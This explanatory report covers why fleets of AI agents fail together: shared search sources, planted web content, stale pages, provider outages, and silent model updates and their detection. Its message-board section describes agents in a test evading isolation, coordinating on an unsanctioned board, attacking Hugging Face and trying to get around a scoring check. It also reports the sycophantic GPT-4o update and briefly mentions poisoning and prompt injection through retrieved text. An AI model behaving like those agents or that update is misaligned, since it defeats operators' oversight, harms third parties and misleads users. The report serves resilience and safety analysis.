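When a traveller asks an agent how large a cabin bag an airline allows, the model turns the question into a search query. A search service looks for matches in its index, a stored copy of documents arranged for fast lookup. A ranking program scores the matches, and passages from the best few enter the model's context. The model writes its answer from those passages. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes consumer AI search products such as Perplexity and ChatGPT Search in much the same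 way.

Each step of retrieval can make agents more alike. Travellers ask the same question in different words, but models may rewrite it into nearly the same query. Agents that use the same search service share an index, so if an airline's new page isn't in it, none of their searches will find it. Ranking then narrows the results to a few pages.

Suppose ten pages give a bag size and one of them is wrong. If 1,000 agents each pick a page at random, an average of 100 will give the wrong size, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. If they all read the same top result, and each page is equally likely to be on top, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 are wrong and a 90% chance that none are. The average is still 100, but the standard deviation is 300.

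### How concentrated the sources are

In March 2026, Liu and colleagues asked ten AI search platforms 120 questions and recorded 17,211 citations. The 20 most-cited sites supplied 20.5% of the citations on DeepSeek and 70.8% on Baidu's Wenxin, with the other platforms in between. Wenxin seems to favor sites owned by Baidu, which received 24.4% of its citations, nearly 14 times their share on other platforms.

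The platforms mostly favoured different sites. On average, two platforms' top-20 lists shared six or seven sites (an overlap of 0.201, the number of sites on both lists divided by the number on either). Google AI and Grok were an exception, sharing eight of their top ten. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) compared ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity on a single day and found that 89.0% of the cited sites, and 96.4% of the cited pages, appeared on only one of the four.

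Products from the same company can draw on different pages. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites an audit of 11,500 queries in which the sources retrieved by Google Search, Google's AI Overviews and Gemini had an average overlap below 0.2. On health questions, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that AI Overviews cited 44.4% of the top five ordinary search results. Compared with ordinary search, AI Overviews cited commercial health publishers more often and government and academic health services less often.

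An operator that moves half its agents to another search service may therefore change much of what those agents read. But different pages can repeat the same press release, and a list of citations doesn't show everything a model used. These audits also covered consumer products, whereas agents inside a company may all search the same collection of policies and manuals, so their sources could overlap almost completely.

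### Shared evidence and shared weights

In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) held the model fixed and varied the evidence. A small language model read memos about fictional companies and estimated their revenue. Each memo was slightly wrong, and the model could add its own errors because it had to do some arithmetic. Bara combined the estimates as if they were independent and calculated a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. The range contained it only 40.0% of the time when all 16 estimates came from one memo, but 92.7% of the time when each came from a different memo.

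The model's weights still contributed to the correlation. When the model read one memo repeatedly, its reading errors had a correlation of 0.719. Combined with Bara's estimates of the size of each error, this implies a correlation of about 0.81 between the total errors of two estimates from the same memo. About 41% of the shared error came from the memo itself and 59% from misreading it in the same way. These misreadings did little harm when each estimate came from a different memo. A different model might have misread the shared memo differently, but the experiment used only one model.

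*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) held the evidence fixed and varied the model. The errors of a Google Gemma judge and a large Alibaba Qwen judge were more alike than those of two Qwen judges of different sizes, so using another company's model gave no extra protection in that test. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) varied the documents given to three models on health questions. All three were most accurate with helpful documents and least accurate with deliberately false ones. These results are averages, so they don't show whether the models failed on the same questions.

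Dividing the evidence among agents can also reduce shared errors. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, model each agent's error as ρ times an error from public documents plus (1 − ρ) times an error from private ones. The correlation between two agents' errors is then:

ρ²σ²pub / [ρ²σ²pub + (1 − ρ)²σ²priv]

The two σ² terms are the variances of the public and private errors. If they are equal, the correlation is 1 when all the evidence is public and 0.5 when ρ is one half. The formula treats the agents' private errors as independent, so it leaves out any mistakes the agents share because of their weights.

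Li and colleagues tested the idea with three copies of GPT-5.4 mini on 375 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Every agent got the most relevant half of the documents, and the researchers divided the rest among them. After the agents exchanged their reasoning, the combined forecasts were right 77.9% of the time, 4 to 8 percentage points better than the strongest alternatives. Removing either the division of evidence or the exchange of reasoning eliminated most of the gain. In one example, agents with identical evidence settled on a forecast that was off by about 67 percentage points, compared with about 6 points when the evidence was divided.

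Giving agents different evidence doesn't always overcome the leanings of the model they share. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), groups of agents running on one model started with different facts and positions, but discussion often pulled them towards the position the model favoured when asked directly. The groups also got 19.2% of cases wrong that the model had answered correctly when it had all the facts. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt a source's error more readily if it matches a wrong answer they already find plausible. A false page may therefore mislead copies of one model more uniformly than a mixed fleet.

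These results suggest that shared evidence is a stronger cause of joint errors than shared weights when the evidence is wrong. When the evidence is sound but hard to interpret, shared weights probably matter more. He and Yu's simulated votes, described earlier, fit this pattern.

### Stale pages

A page can become wrong without anyone editing it. If an airline reduces its bag limit on 1 June, a travel guide that was accurate on 31 May will mislead every agent that relies on it from then on.

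Like a cache, a search index can keep the old copy of a page after someone corrects the original, so agents on different services may get the correction on different days. Checking dates helps only partly, because a site that copied the old limit last week may look newer than the airline's own page.

### Planted content

People can also publish false content for agents to find. Early poisoning research showed that an attacker who could add documents directly to a retrieval collection could corrupt a model's answers, and other early work demonstrated prompt injection through retrieved text. Later researchers asked whether an attacker needed special access.

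In April 2026, Liu and colleagues used ordinary accounts on nine public sites to publish articles about a concept they had invented. Eight of the ten AI search platforms they tested cited the articles within seven days. So using different models didn't stop the false content from spreading, but the researchers had picked sites that the platforms already favoured. The result doesn't show that a single page could reach all eight.

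The false content had less effect when there was more existing material on the topic. Once a platform had cited an article about the invented concept, 62.9% of its later answers on the topic cited such an article, and 32.2% repeated a distinctive claim from the articles. On an already widely discussed topic, the figures were 18.8% and 3.5%. Fleets are probably most exposed on obscure questions, such as how to configure a new software package, because only one relevant page may exist.

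*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) found that research agents tend to use content that recurs across the pages they retrieve, so copies of one false article could pass for independent confirmation. Software can't easily detect from the wording that reports share a source. When Bara grouped reports by similarity, changing the writing style changed the average number of groups by about 1.4, while increasing the number of actual sources from one to four changed it by only 0.04.

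Some of the repeated text may come from AI systems. *User First Intelligence* cites an audit in which a detector classified about 16% of the sources cited by four AI search products as AI-generated, though such detectors make mistakes. If one agent publishes an error and others retrieve it, the failure spreads by contagion even if the agents never exchange messages.

### When the shared source is right

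A good source can correct many agents at once. *Knowledge Retrieval Based on Generative AI* (2025) gave four models access to a collection of financial regulations, and their results on 855 insurance questions improved by 2.34% to 15.09%. The source had to suit the task, because Chinese Wikipedia had been little help with specialised questions.

Retrieval may even correct errors that a vote among models can't. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them, but the majority often outvoted it. The study recommends better models or reliable sources instead of voting, and an accurate copy of the relevant statute could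 correct all 15 models.

A shared source can make failures less common but more correlated. Suppose two agents each fail 30% of tasks, and both fail on the same 20% of tasks, so the correlation between their failures is about 0.52. With a good shared source, each might fail only the 5% of tasks where the source is wrong. Joint failures would then fall from 20% to 5%, even though the correlation would rise to 1.

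### Shared memory and messages

One agent's wrong note in shared memory can mislead every agent that reads it, and so can a note that is correct only for the case it was written about. For example, "Checked bags are free" may be right for the passenger whose ticket the agent was handling and wrong for the next one. *Right Answers, Wrong States* (2026) describes failures in which shared information supports one narrow decision but misleads agents that reuse it more broadly.

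The order in which agents see information also matters. In the same study, showing agents the shared context before their discussion helped little when the context was reliable and consistently did harm when it was corrupted. Agents were better protected if they first reasoned from their own evidence.

Messages between agents can spread an error from some of them to the whole group. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu had models answer questions, told them how their peers had voted and let them revise their answers. On questions that invite common misconceptions, groups that started mostly right ended with 71% to 100% accuracy, while groups that started mostly wrong ended with 0% to 32%. A misconception in the weights can therefore give most agents the same wrong answer, which the rest can then adopt from their peers. Raising the number of agents from 6 to 24 made no difference. Groups of different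 models scored 60% to 66%, below the 71% to 77% of their best member.

### The OpenAI message board

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, intending to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), led by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

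The timing of the attack suggests that participation spread through the message channel. After one agent reported a breakthrough on 11 July, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90%. The agents had the same weights before and after the report, so weights alone can't explain the increase.

The board probably arose from something the agents had in common, such as their weights, their tasks or the internal service that let them notice one another. OpenAI had erased an earlier board and its messages on 6 July, but by 8 July newly started agents were communicating again. They set up two boards about five hours apart, and the founder of the larger one didn't know about the other. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, which gave them the same reason to look for help.

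A shared document also contributed. The agents had read the research paper about the test and inferred that a scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, but OpenAI had not set up any such check. Newcomers picked up this false belief from the board, and much of the agents' joint work, including the attack, came from attempts to get around the imaginary check.

Similar weights may also have made the channel more effective. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran one research model and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. They often understood messages that seemed too terse to make sense, and METR suggests this may be because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. But the same weights didn't always lead to the same choice, as at least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it.

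The incident can't show how much each factor contributed. METR's transcripts came almost entirely from agents that had used the board, so there was no comparison group of agents with the same model and tasks but without the board. Both models also came from OpenAI. METR had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, and it found errors in their work.

The board spread corrections as well as errors. One agent made a wrong prediction about when the agents' working environments would next restart, and others quickly refuted it. Another agent tried a risky experiment that appeared to end its run permanently, and agents on the board then warned the rest not to repeat it.

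## Outages at model providers and their suppliers

A provider outage stops more agents more quickly than most faults in other layers, because an agent calls its model on every turn, often several times a minute. However, agents can't do much harm while their model is unavailable.

### When the model stops answering

In an outage, the scaffold gets an error or no reply from the model, so it has no instructions for using its tools, even though the tools may still work. Because the scaffold calls the model between tool calls, the outage usually interrupts an agent between two actions. A refund agent might have paid a customer but not yet marked the order as refunded, and the record stays wrong until someone finishes the task. *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) points out that a failed agent request can represent minutes of work and several partly completed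 changes, whereas a failed chat request loses one reply.

The error returned during an outage can also mislead operators. On 2 June 2026, a configuration change at OpenAI caused an internal service to repeatedly open connections to a shared system, which used up capacity. According to OpenAI (2026), this disabled a component that enforces usage limits, and Codex requests returned the standard code for "too many requests". An operator who believed the code might have paid for a higher limit, which would not have helped.

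Scaffolds commonly retry a failed request. If each attempt fails with probability p and the scaffold retries up to three times, the average number of attempts per request is:

1 + p + p² + p³

Suppose a fault leaves a provider able to answer only half its usual requests. Retries add traffic, so more attempts fail and cause more retries. The load settles at about 3.1 times the normal level, with 84% of attempts failing, and only half the requests get an answer. This assumes that rejecting a request uses no capacity. If it uses some, fewer than half get an answer. Agents that fail together and wait the same fixed time also retry together, so engineers usually make each wait longer than the last and add a random delay.

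When a provider fails, the scaffold can send its requests to a second provider, which is called failover, but the extra traffic can overload the second provider. Suppose one company handles 60% of all requests and another handles 40% but has capacity for 50%. If the first fails and a fifth of its traffic moves to the second, the second has to handle 52%. Tauschek raises this as a risk and doesn't cite a confirmed case between model providers, but a similar overload has happened inside one company. On 14 July 2026, OpenAI accidentally routed too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to a small part of its capacity, which caused errors for about 40 minutes (OpenAI, 2026).

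Failover also changes the model. Tauschek advises operators to test the backup in advance on their real prompts, tool calls and safety rules. If an operator skips this and the backup mishandles an instruction, the whole fleet starts making the same mistake when it switches.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

Claude, Grok and ChatGPT had overlapping outages on the morning of 3 September 2026, Pacific time. The table combines times from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

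| Service | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Company's stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's website, API, Claude Code and Cowork | About 13:23 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok's website, apps and API, and Grok on X | 13:30 | About 17:00 | An outage at a compute centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | First fix at 15:17, resolved at 16:55 | A routing error for the first errors, none given for later ones |

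SpaceXAI, the current name of the company behind Grok, apologised to its users and to its "impacted compute partners". It did not name the partners or explain what had gone wrong in Memphis. Musk said only that the company was taking corrective action.

Anthropic is one of those partners. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) reports that in May Anthropic agreed to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with the equivalent of about 276,000 Nvidia H100 chips. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) gives the price as $1.25 billion a month and cites Bloomberg's finding that SpaceX had struggled to link the site to its other data centres for its own models.

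Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) describes a Memphis data centre, larger than Colossus 1, that Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI all use. A fault there, or in a power or network connection that serves both sites, could have stopped Claude and Grok at once. A fault confined to Colossus 1 would not easily explain the Grok outage, because Anthropic was using all of that site. Claude's and Grok's problems began within about seven minutes of each other, which is consistent with a shared fault. Claude recovered about 45 minutes before Grok, which is also consistent with one if Anthropic moved its traffic to other data centres.

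Anthropic has not said whether its infrastructure issue was in Memphis. It blamed a different incident six days earlier on "an upstream cloud provider", as Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* points out. Its silence this time is therefore weak evidence against a supplier fault.

The case for including ChatGPT is weaker still. Its problems started more than an hour after the others, and WIRED reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic cited an external source. Tauschek suggests that traffic leaving the failed services may have put pressure on the remaining ones, but OpenAI attributed the first errors to its own routing. Some press coverage blamed Microsoft's Azure cloud, yet Notebookcheck found no entry for that day in Azure's incident history. Users also complained about Gemini, though Google did not report an incident. There is no confirmed common cause for all three outages, as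 Xinhua and CircleID noted at the time.

Outages are frequent enough that some would overlap by chance, so simultaneous outages at different providers may be coincidental. OpenAI listed 36 incidents in July and 19 in August, by Notebookcheck's count. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026), a summary of data from the complaint-tracking site Downdetector, reports 51 high-disruption days across four major AI apps in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier. A day counts if a service gets more than ten times its usual number of complaints, though complaints depend on how many people use a service as well as how badly it fails.

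The outages overlapped less for agents than the headlines implied. OpenAI's notice covered ChatGPT and Codex but not its API. A company whose agents switched from Claude to OpenAI's API that morning may have been able to keep working, but a developer who switched from Claude Code to Codex may not have been.

### When a supplier fails

The AWS outage of October 2025 is the clearest example of a supplier's fault spreading to many services. According to Tauschek, the fault began in the automated system that publishes network addresses for DynamoDB, an AWS database service. A race condition, a bug in which the result depends on the order in which processes finish, left the address record for the us-east-1 region empty, so other programs could no longer find the database.

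The failure spread to AWS services that start new machines, balance traffic and check users' identities. Even after DynamoDB came back, backlogs kept some of these services from recovering. The outage lasted more than 14 hours and disrupted ChatGPT, Slack, Snapchat and some of Amazon's own products. An operator whose agent used a ChatGPT product to write reports and Slack to deliver them could have lost both because of the same empty record, even though different companies run them.

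Buying from two cloud companies doesn't always protect a fleet from an outage at one of them. In June 2025, Google Cloud copied a faulty policy update to all its regions within seconds, and many of its services returned errors for about three hours. Several Cloudflare services also failed because they relied on outside storage that went down with Google Cloud.

A supplier's protections can also prolong an outage. On 23 July 2026, the maintenance system of one of OpenAI's infrastructure suppliers applied routine work to more network devices than intended and removed routes that carried traffic between regions. ChatGPT, the API and Codex had begun to recover when the supplier's automated defence against denial-of-service attacks began dropping traffic in more regions. OpenAI (2026) reports that the disruption lasted nearly seven hours in total.

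By contrast, an outage can be brief if the fault is confined to one region and the provider has spare capacity elsewhere. Four days earlier, maintenance in one region had disabled part of an identity service, and OpenAI restored ChatGPT within an hour by redirecting traffic to other regions (OpenAI, 2026).

Two outages on the same day can also be hard to tell apart. A Microsoft 365 fault broke the mail, calendar and search tools in Claude's Microsoft connector for about 24 hours on 12 and 13 November 2026. Anthropic's status log (2026) shows that Claude's website, API and other connectors had a separate incident during the same period. An operator whose agent failed to read email while both incidents were under way could have blamed either company.

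### Uptime and the two-provider calculation

Providers publish each service's uptime over the past 90 days as a percentage. The June and August figures here come from Anthropic's status pages (Anthropic, 2026; Anthropic, 2026), and the September figures come from Notebookcheck.

| Service | 10 June 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | 99.17% | 99.46% | 99.5% |
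| Claude Code | 99.02% | 99.38% | 99.44% |
| claude.ai | 98.82% | 99.36% | 99.4% |
| OpenAI APIs | | | 99.94% |
| ChatGPT | | | 99.64% |
| Codex | | | 100% |

These figures probably understate how often agents get errors. Codex had a perfect score for a period when OpenAI reported Codex errors on 19 July, 23 July and 3 September. The percentage evidently leaves out at least some partial failures, and the two companies may count them differently, so the table is a poor guide to which company is more reliable.

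Taken at face value, the September figures mean that over 90 days the Claude API was down for 648 minutes and OpenAI's APIs for 78. If the two fail independently, the chance that both are down at a given moment is 0.005 × 0.0006, or three in a million. An agent that can switch instantly between them would then have 99.9997% availability and lose about 23 seconds in 90 days.

Now suppose both providers depend on one supplier, such as a cloud region or a network company, and both go down when it does. The chance that both are down becomes:

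s + (1 − s) × q₁ × q₂

Here s is the share of time the supplier is down, and q₁ and q₂ are each provider's chance of being down for its own reasons while the supplier is working. In the next table, each provider's total downtime stays the same, and only the share of OpenAI's downtime that comes from the shared supplier changes.

| Share of OpenAI's downtime due to the shared supplier | Both down over 90 days | Agent's availability |
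|---|---|---|
| None | 23 seconds | 99.9997% |
| 10% | 8 minutes | 99.994% |
| 50% | 39 minutes | 99.97% |
| All | 78 minutes | 99.94% |

Even a small shared dependency accounts for most of the remaining downtime. If the supplier causes a tenth of OpenAI's outages, the agent is down about 20 times as long as it would be with independent providers. If the supplier causes all of them, an agent that already uses OpenAI gains nothing by adding Claude. The true fraction is unknown, and Notebookcheck notes that outsiders can rarely tell which infrastructure two providers share.

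Unreliable failover can matter as much as a shared supplier. If failover to a second provider fails one time in ten, agents that normally use the Claude API lose about 65 minutes in 90 days, even when the two providers have no dependencies in common. Failover could fail because the backup is untested, a password has expired or the second provider lacks capacity.

An operator can also run the same model on another host. Anthropic's status page lists Claude on AWS, Microsoft Foundry and Google Cloud separately from Anthropic's own API, so agents may be able to reach the same model elsewhere when the API is down. Switching hosts protects against faults in the API, but not against the failure of a supplier that both hosts use. Agents on two different models can also stop together if both models run in the same data centre. Shared weights are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for agents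 to stop together in an outage.

### When stopping does harm

For most coding and customer-service work, an outage only delays the work. Users see errors within minutes, so it is easier to deal with than degraded output from a model that still responds.

An outage is more dangerous when people rely on an agent to act. A fleet that screens payments for fraud or watches a network for intruders provides no protection while it is down, and attackers can learn of the outage from the news. If an agent that pages a nurse about abnormal readings is down for even an hour, patients can be harmed.

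Such failures can also be hard to notice. If an agent sends a message only when it finds a problem, its users cannot tell whether a silent agent has found nothing or has stopped running. During the November incident, Anthropic reported that scheduled tasks were running more than two hours late and that some had not run at all. A person relying on one of those tasks for warnings would have had no reason to notice the failure. A separate program can reduce this risk by raising an alarm whenever an agent fails to check in on time.

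An outage can also cause damage by interrupting an agent partway through a task. An agent might turn off an alarm before maintenance, or open a firewall to copy a file, and lose access to its model before it can reverse the change. If each of 1,000 agents spends 5% of its working time between two steps that must both happen, an outage that stops them all would leave about 50 tasks half finished. Staff who normally repair one or two a day would have to find and fix all 50, perhaps without the AI tools they usually use.

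Further failures can occur when the service returns. Thousands of agents may resume within minutes and send their delayed requests together, which can overload the provider again. Each agent also resumes its task with information from before the outage, so a purchasing agent might place an order at a price that is three hours old. Some connections may need to be restored by hand. After the September outage, OpenAI warned that some people who controlled Codex from a phone might have to pair the device again.

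Tauschek recommends saving an agent's progress outside the provider's systems and making its actions safe to repeat, which would prevent the duplicate payments described earlier. Tauschek also recommends circuit breakers, which stop a scaffold from sending requests after repeated failures, and deciding in advance which work can wait and which must pass to people. For example, report writing can wait until the model is back, but payment screening needs staff or simpler software that can take over within minutes.

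## Unannounced changes to hosted models

A provider can change a hosted model without interrupting service. Agents that call the model may then get different answers than they did the week before, and usually nothing in the response reveals the change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as one that materially affects what users see and that the provider does not publicly disclose.

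### New weights, new serving, new settings

A provider may replace a model's weights without changing its name. DeepSeek has offered a model called "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has used that name for several successive versions. It recorded such an upgrade in its changelog, but a customer who didn't read it would have seen the same name before and after.

The provider may instead keep the weights and run them differently. It can move them to other chips, route requests to other servers, or change how its software picks each word from the model's probabilities. It can also quantize the model, which means storing its weights less precisely to save money. Quantization is a borderline case, and Abraham and Bucknall count it as a change to the model itself.

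Finally, the provider may alter a setting, such as how long the model reasons before it answers. Anthropic did this in March 2026 when it lowered Claude Code's default effort, as described earlier. It explained the change in a message inside the product, so people using Claude Code interactively were notified, but a company that ran it from an automated script could easily have missed the message.

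A serving fault, a bad setting or worse weights can each degrade every dependent agent at the same moment, with much the same symptoms, but the remedies differ. Moving to another host of the same model can get around a serving fault. A bad setting may need only a one-line configuration change. If the weights are worse, the operator needs an older version or a different model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

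OpenAI began rolling out new weights for GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had recognised the problem by Sunday and changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, all with the same default personality.

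OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial. One change rewarded responses that earned a thumbs-up from users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI overruled them because the small group of users in a trial seemed to like the update. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so flattery could have raised the model's score both in training and in the test meant to catch training mistakes.

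OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. It has since promised to announce even small updates to ChatGPT's models. OpenAI's account of the update covers only ChatGPT, so agents that called GPT-4o through the API may not have received it.

### Anthropic's three serving bugs

In August and September 2025, three bugs made Claude's answers worse although Anthropic had not changed the weights. The dates and shares in the table come from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

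| Bug | Effect | Models and dates | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; fix began 4 September | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Faulty server configuration | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September | No share published |
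| Compiler bug | The software sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | Haiku 3.5, late August–4 September; probably Opus 3, until 12 September | No share published |

On 29 August, engineers made an unrelated change to how they balanced traffic between servers, which caused the routing error to send many more requests to the wrong ones. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the incident had at least one message misrouted.

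A workaround for a different fault had hidden the compiler bug since December 2024. To choose a word, Anthropic's software ranks the model's probabilities across many chips, and it used a fast approximate method to find the highest ones. The bug sometimes made that method return completely wrong results. Anthropic removed the workaround in August because it thought it had solved the underlying problem. Afterwards, the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next.

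Agents with identical weights had very different exposure to the bugs. At its peak, the routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests overall, but 0.18% of those on Amazon's Bedrock service and less than 0.0004% on Google Cloud. The other two bugs did not affect either platform. If a fleet had split its Sonnet 4 agents between Anthropic's API and Bedrock, its failures would therefore have been much less correlated, even without a second model.

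Routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request went to a wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too. Suppose an agent calls its model 50 times per task and 0.8% of calls are misrouted. If the provider assigned each call at random, about a third of tasks would include at least one misrouted call. If all the calls in a task went to the same server, only 0.8% of tasks would be affected, but every call in those tasks would be misrouted. An agent can often recover from one poor answer but is less likely to recover from 50.

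Anthropic's evaluations missed the bugs partly because Claude often corrected an isolated mistake before the test ended. The evaluations were also noisy, and Anthropic was not running them continuously on the systems that served customers. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Symptoms differed by platform, so users' reports did not point to a single cause. According to Anthropic's status notice *Model output quality* (2025), the company opened a public incident in the first week of September, about four weeks after the first bug appeared.

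### How an outsider can detect a change

The simplest check is to send the same prompts every day and compare the scores. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual trial in which a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The researchers suspected a silent infrastructure change. But models choose words partly at random, so a single failure could also be due to chance.

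A two-sample test takes that randomness into account. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect one set of answers from a trusted reference and another from the API under test. To check for change over time, the reference can be the same API at an earlier date. They count two answers to the same prompt as similar if they have the same characters in many of the same positions, then calculate:

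D = average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If both sets come from the same model, run in the same way, the three averages should be about equal and D will be close to zero. To learn how large D can get by chance, the tester repeatedly mixes the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates D. If fewer than 5% of these shuffles produce a D at least as large as the original, the tester concludes that the two sources differ.

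With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantization. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied a stricter version to 31 hosted copies of Meta's Llama models, using Meta's published weights as the reference. Eleven copies differed from the reference, some by as much as an entirely different model would have. This shows that hosts were running the same named model differently, but not that any of them changed it during the study. Different answers can also be just as good.

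Later methods are cheap enough to run all the time. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (each a model at a particular host) every hour for over four months. They recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible first words of its reply. At GPT-4.1's prices, this costs 14 cents a year per endpoint, against $146 for model equality testing. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three involved open-weight models, which anyone can download and which users might expect to stay the same.

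None of the 19 endpoints hosted by OpenAI appeared to change, but GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure did. The researchers asked several hosts about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The 37 are unconfirmed, so some could be harmless adjustments.

Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a popular gateway to many hosts, reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes without them. At the lowest randomness setting, a model almost always starts its reply to a given prompt with the same word. For a few prompts, however, two words are nearly tied, and even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. The researchers find five such prompts and send each one three times a day. If the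 model has not changed and each tie is even, the three replies to any one prompt will match a quarter of the time, but the replies will match for all five prompts only about one time in 1,000.

The method found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study, but the two studies used different endpoints and thresholds. The host's public changelog confirmed one of the eight.

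Neither method shows what changed or whether the model got worse. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported large differences between the March and June versions of GPT-4, which many readers took as proof that it had lost ability. Critics pointed out that the June version often put formatting marks around its code, which the test counted as failure even if the code was correct. In a test of recognising prime numbers, every number was prime, so switching from usually answering "yes" to usually answering "no" looked like a loss of mathematical ability. For an agent, though, a change in habit can be as damaging as a lost ability. A scaffold that expects bare code may fail on formatted code, and if it does, every other copy of that scaffold will fail too.

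Changes that affect only some requests are much harder to detect. If a provider sends 10% of requests to another model, D is a hundredth of what it would be if every request went there, because D is proportional to the square of the share. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore scores individual responses and counts those that the advertised model would have been very unlikely to write. It has to allow for the many legitimate ways honest providers run the same model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit that found widespread substitution among unofficial resellers, recommends daily checks because resellers switch models while keeping the same name.

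Contracts can also hinder testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine model developers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage outside testing.

### What version pinning fixes

A deployer can pin a model by requesting a dated version instead of a general name, or alias, which developers deliberately redirect to newer versions. Anthropic's documentation, as quoted by Abraham and Bucknall, describes aliases that "update over time", and Google's describes an automatic alias that always points to the latest stable Gemini model. All nine developers in the study offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented a version that customers could pin, and only two published a central list of the version each alias currently pointed to.

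Pinning a model version protects against new weights behind an alias, as long as the provider keeps serving the same weights under the pinned name. It would not have helped with Anthropic's routing error, because a request could name the right version and still reach the wrong server. A provider can also change a safety classifier or a routing rule around a pinned model. Setting the temperature to zero makes answers more repeatable, but it doesn't stop the provider from changing the model. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that gave outsiders enough information to verify that the model answering their requests was the one in its published safety evaluations.

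A host can switch to a different model even when a customer requests a full version number. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different, larger model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, as its changelog confirmed. Six days earlier, Together had redirected one DeepSeek version to a newer one, and Chauvin and colleagues detected changes to the same DeepSeek version at two other hosts. They suggest that those hosts may have made a similar swap. If so, an operator that used several hosts as backups for one another could have had its model replaced at all of them.

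Pinned versions also expire when providers retire old models. Until then, pinning spreads changes out, because each deployer can test the new version and switch when ready. A retirement date pushes those who wait to switch at about the same time. Suppose 200 companies pin a version that has six months left. At an even pace, about eight would switch each week, but if half of them waited until the final week, 100 would switch in that week.

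Those 100 companies might then discover the same incompatibilities at the same time. *Test Before You Deploy* reports small differences between Claude versions that can break software. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python, and other versions returned errors too early or returned a different type of error. Developers can correct their prompts if they find such a problem before the deadline, but after that they can no longer go back to the earlier version.

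### Partial rollouts

A gradual rollout, like the ones Anthropic now plans for Claude Code, could have limited the reach of the GPT-4o update. OpenAI took about three days to recognise the problem, and by then everyone had the new version. If OpenAI had added 10% of users a day, about 40% would have had the update by that Sunday, the fourth day.

A slow rollout helps only if someone is measuring the right thing. OpenAI had tested the update on a small group of users, who rated it favourably. Anthropic also deploys to a small group first, but this did not catch any of the three serving bugs. Exposing fewer agents also means there are fewer failures to notice, and reports from affected customers conflict with those from everyone else. This happened to Anthropic in August 2025, when some users complained while others saw steady performance.

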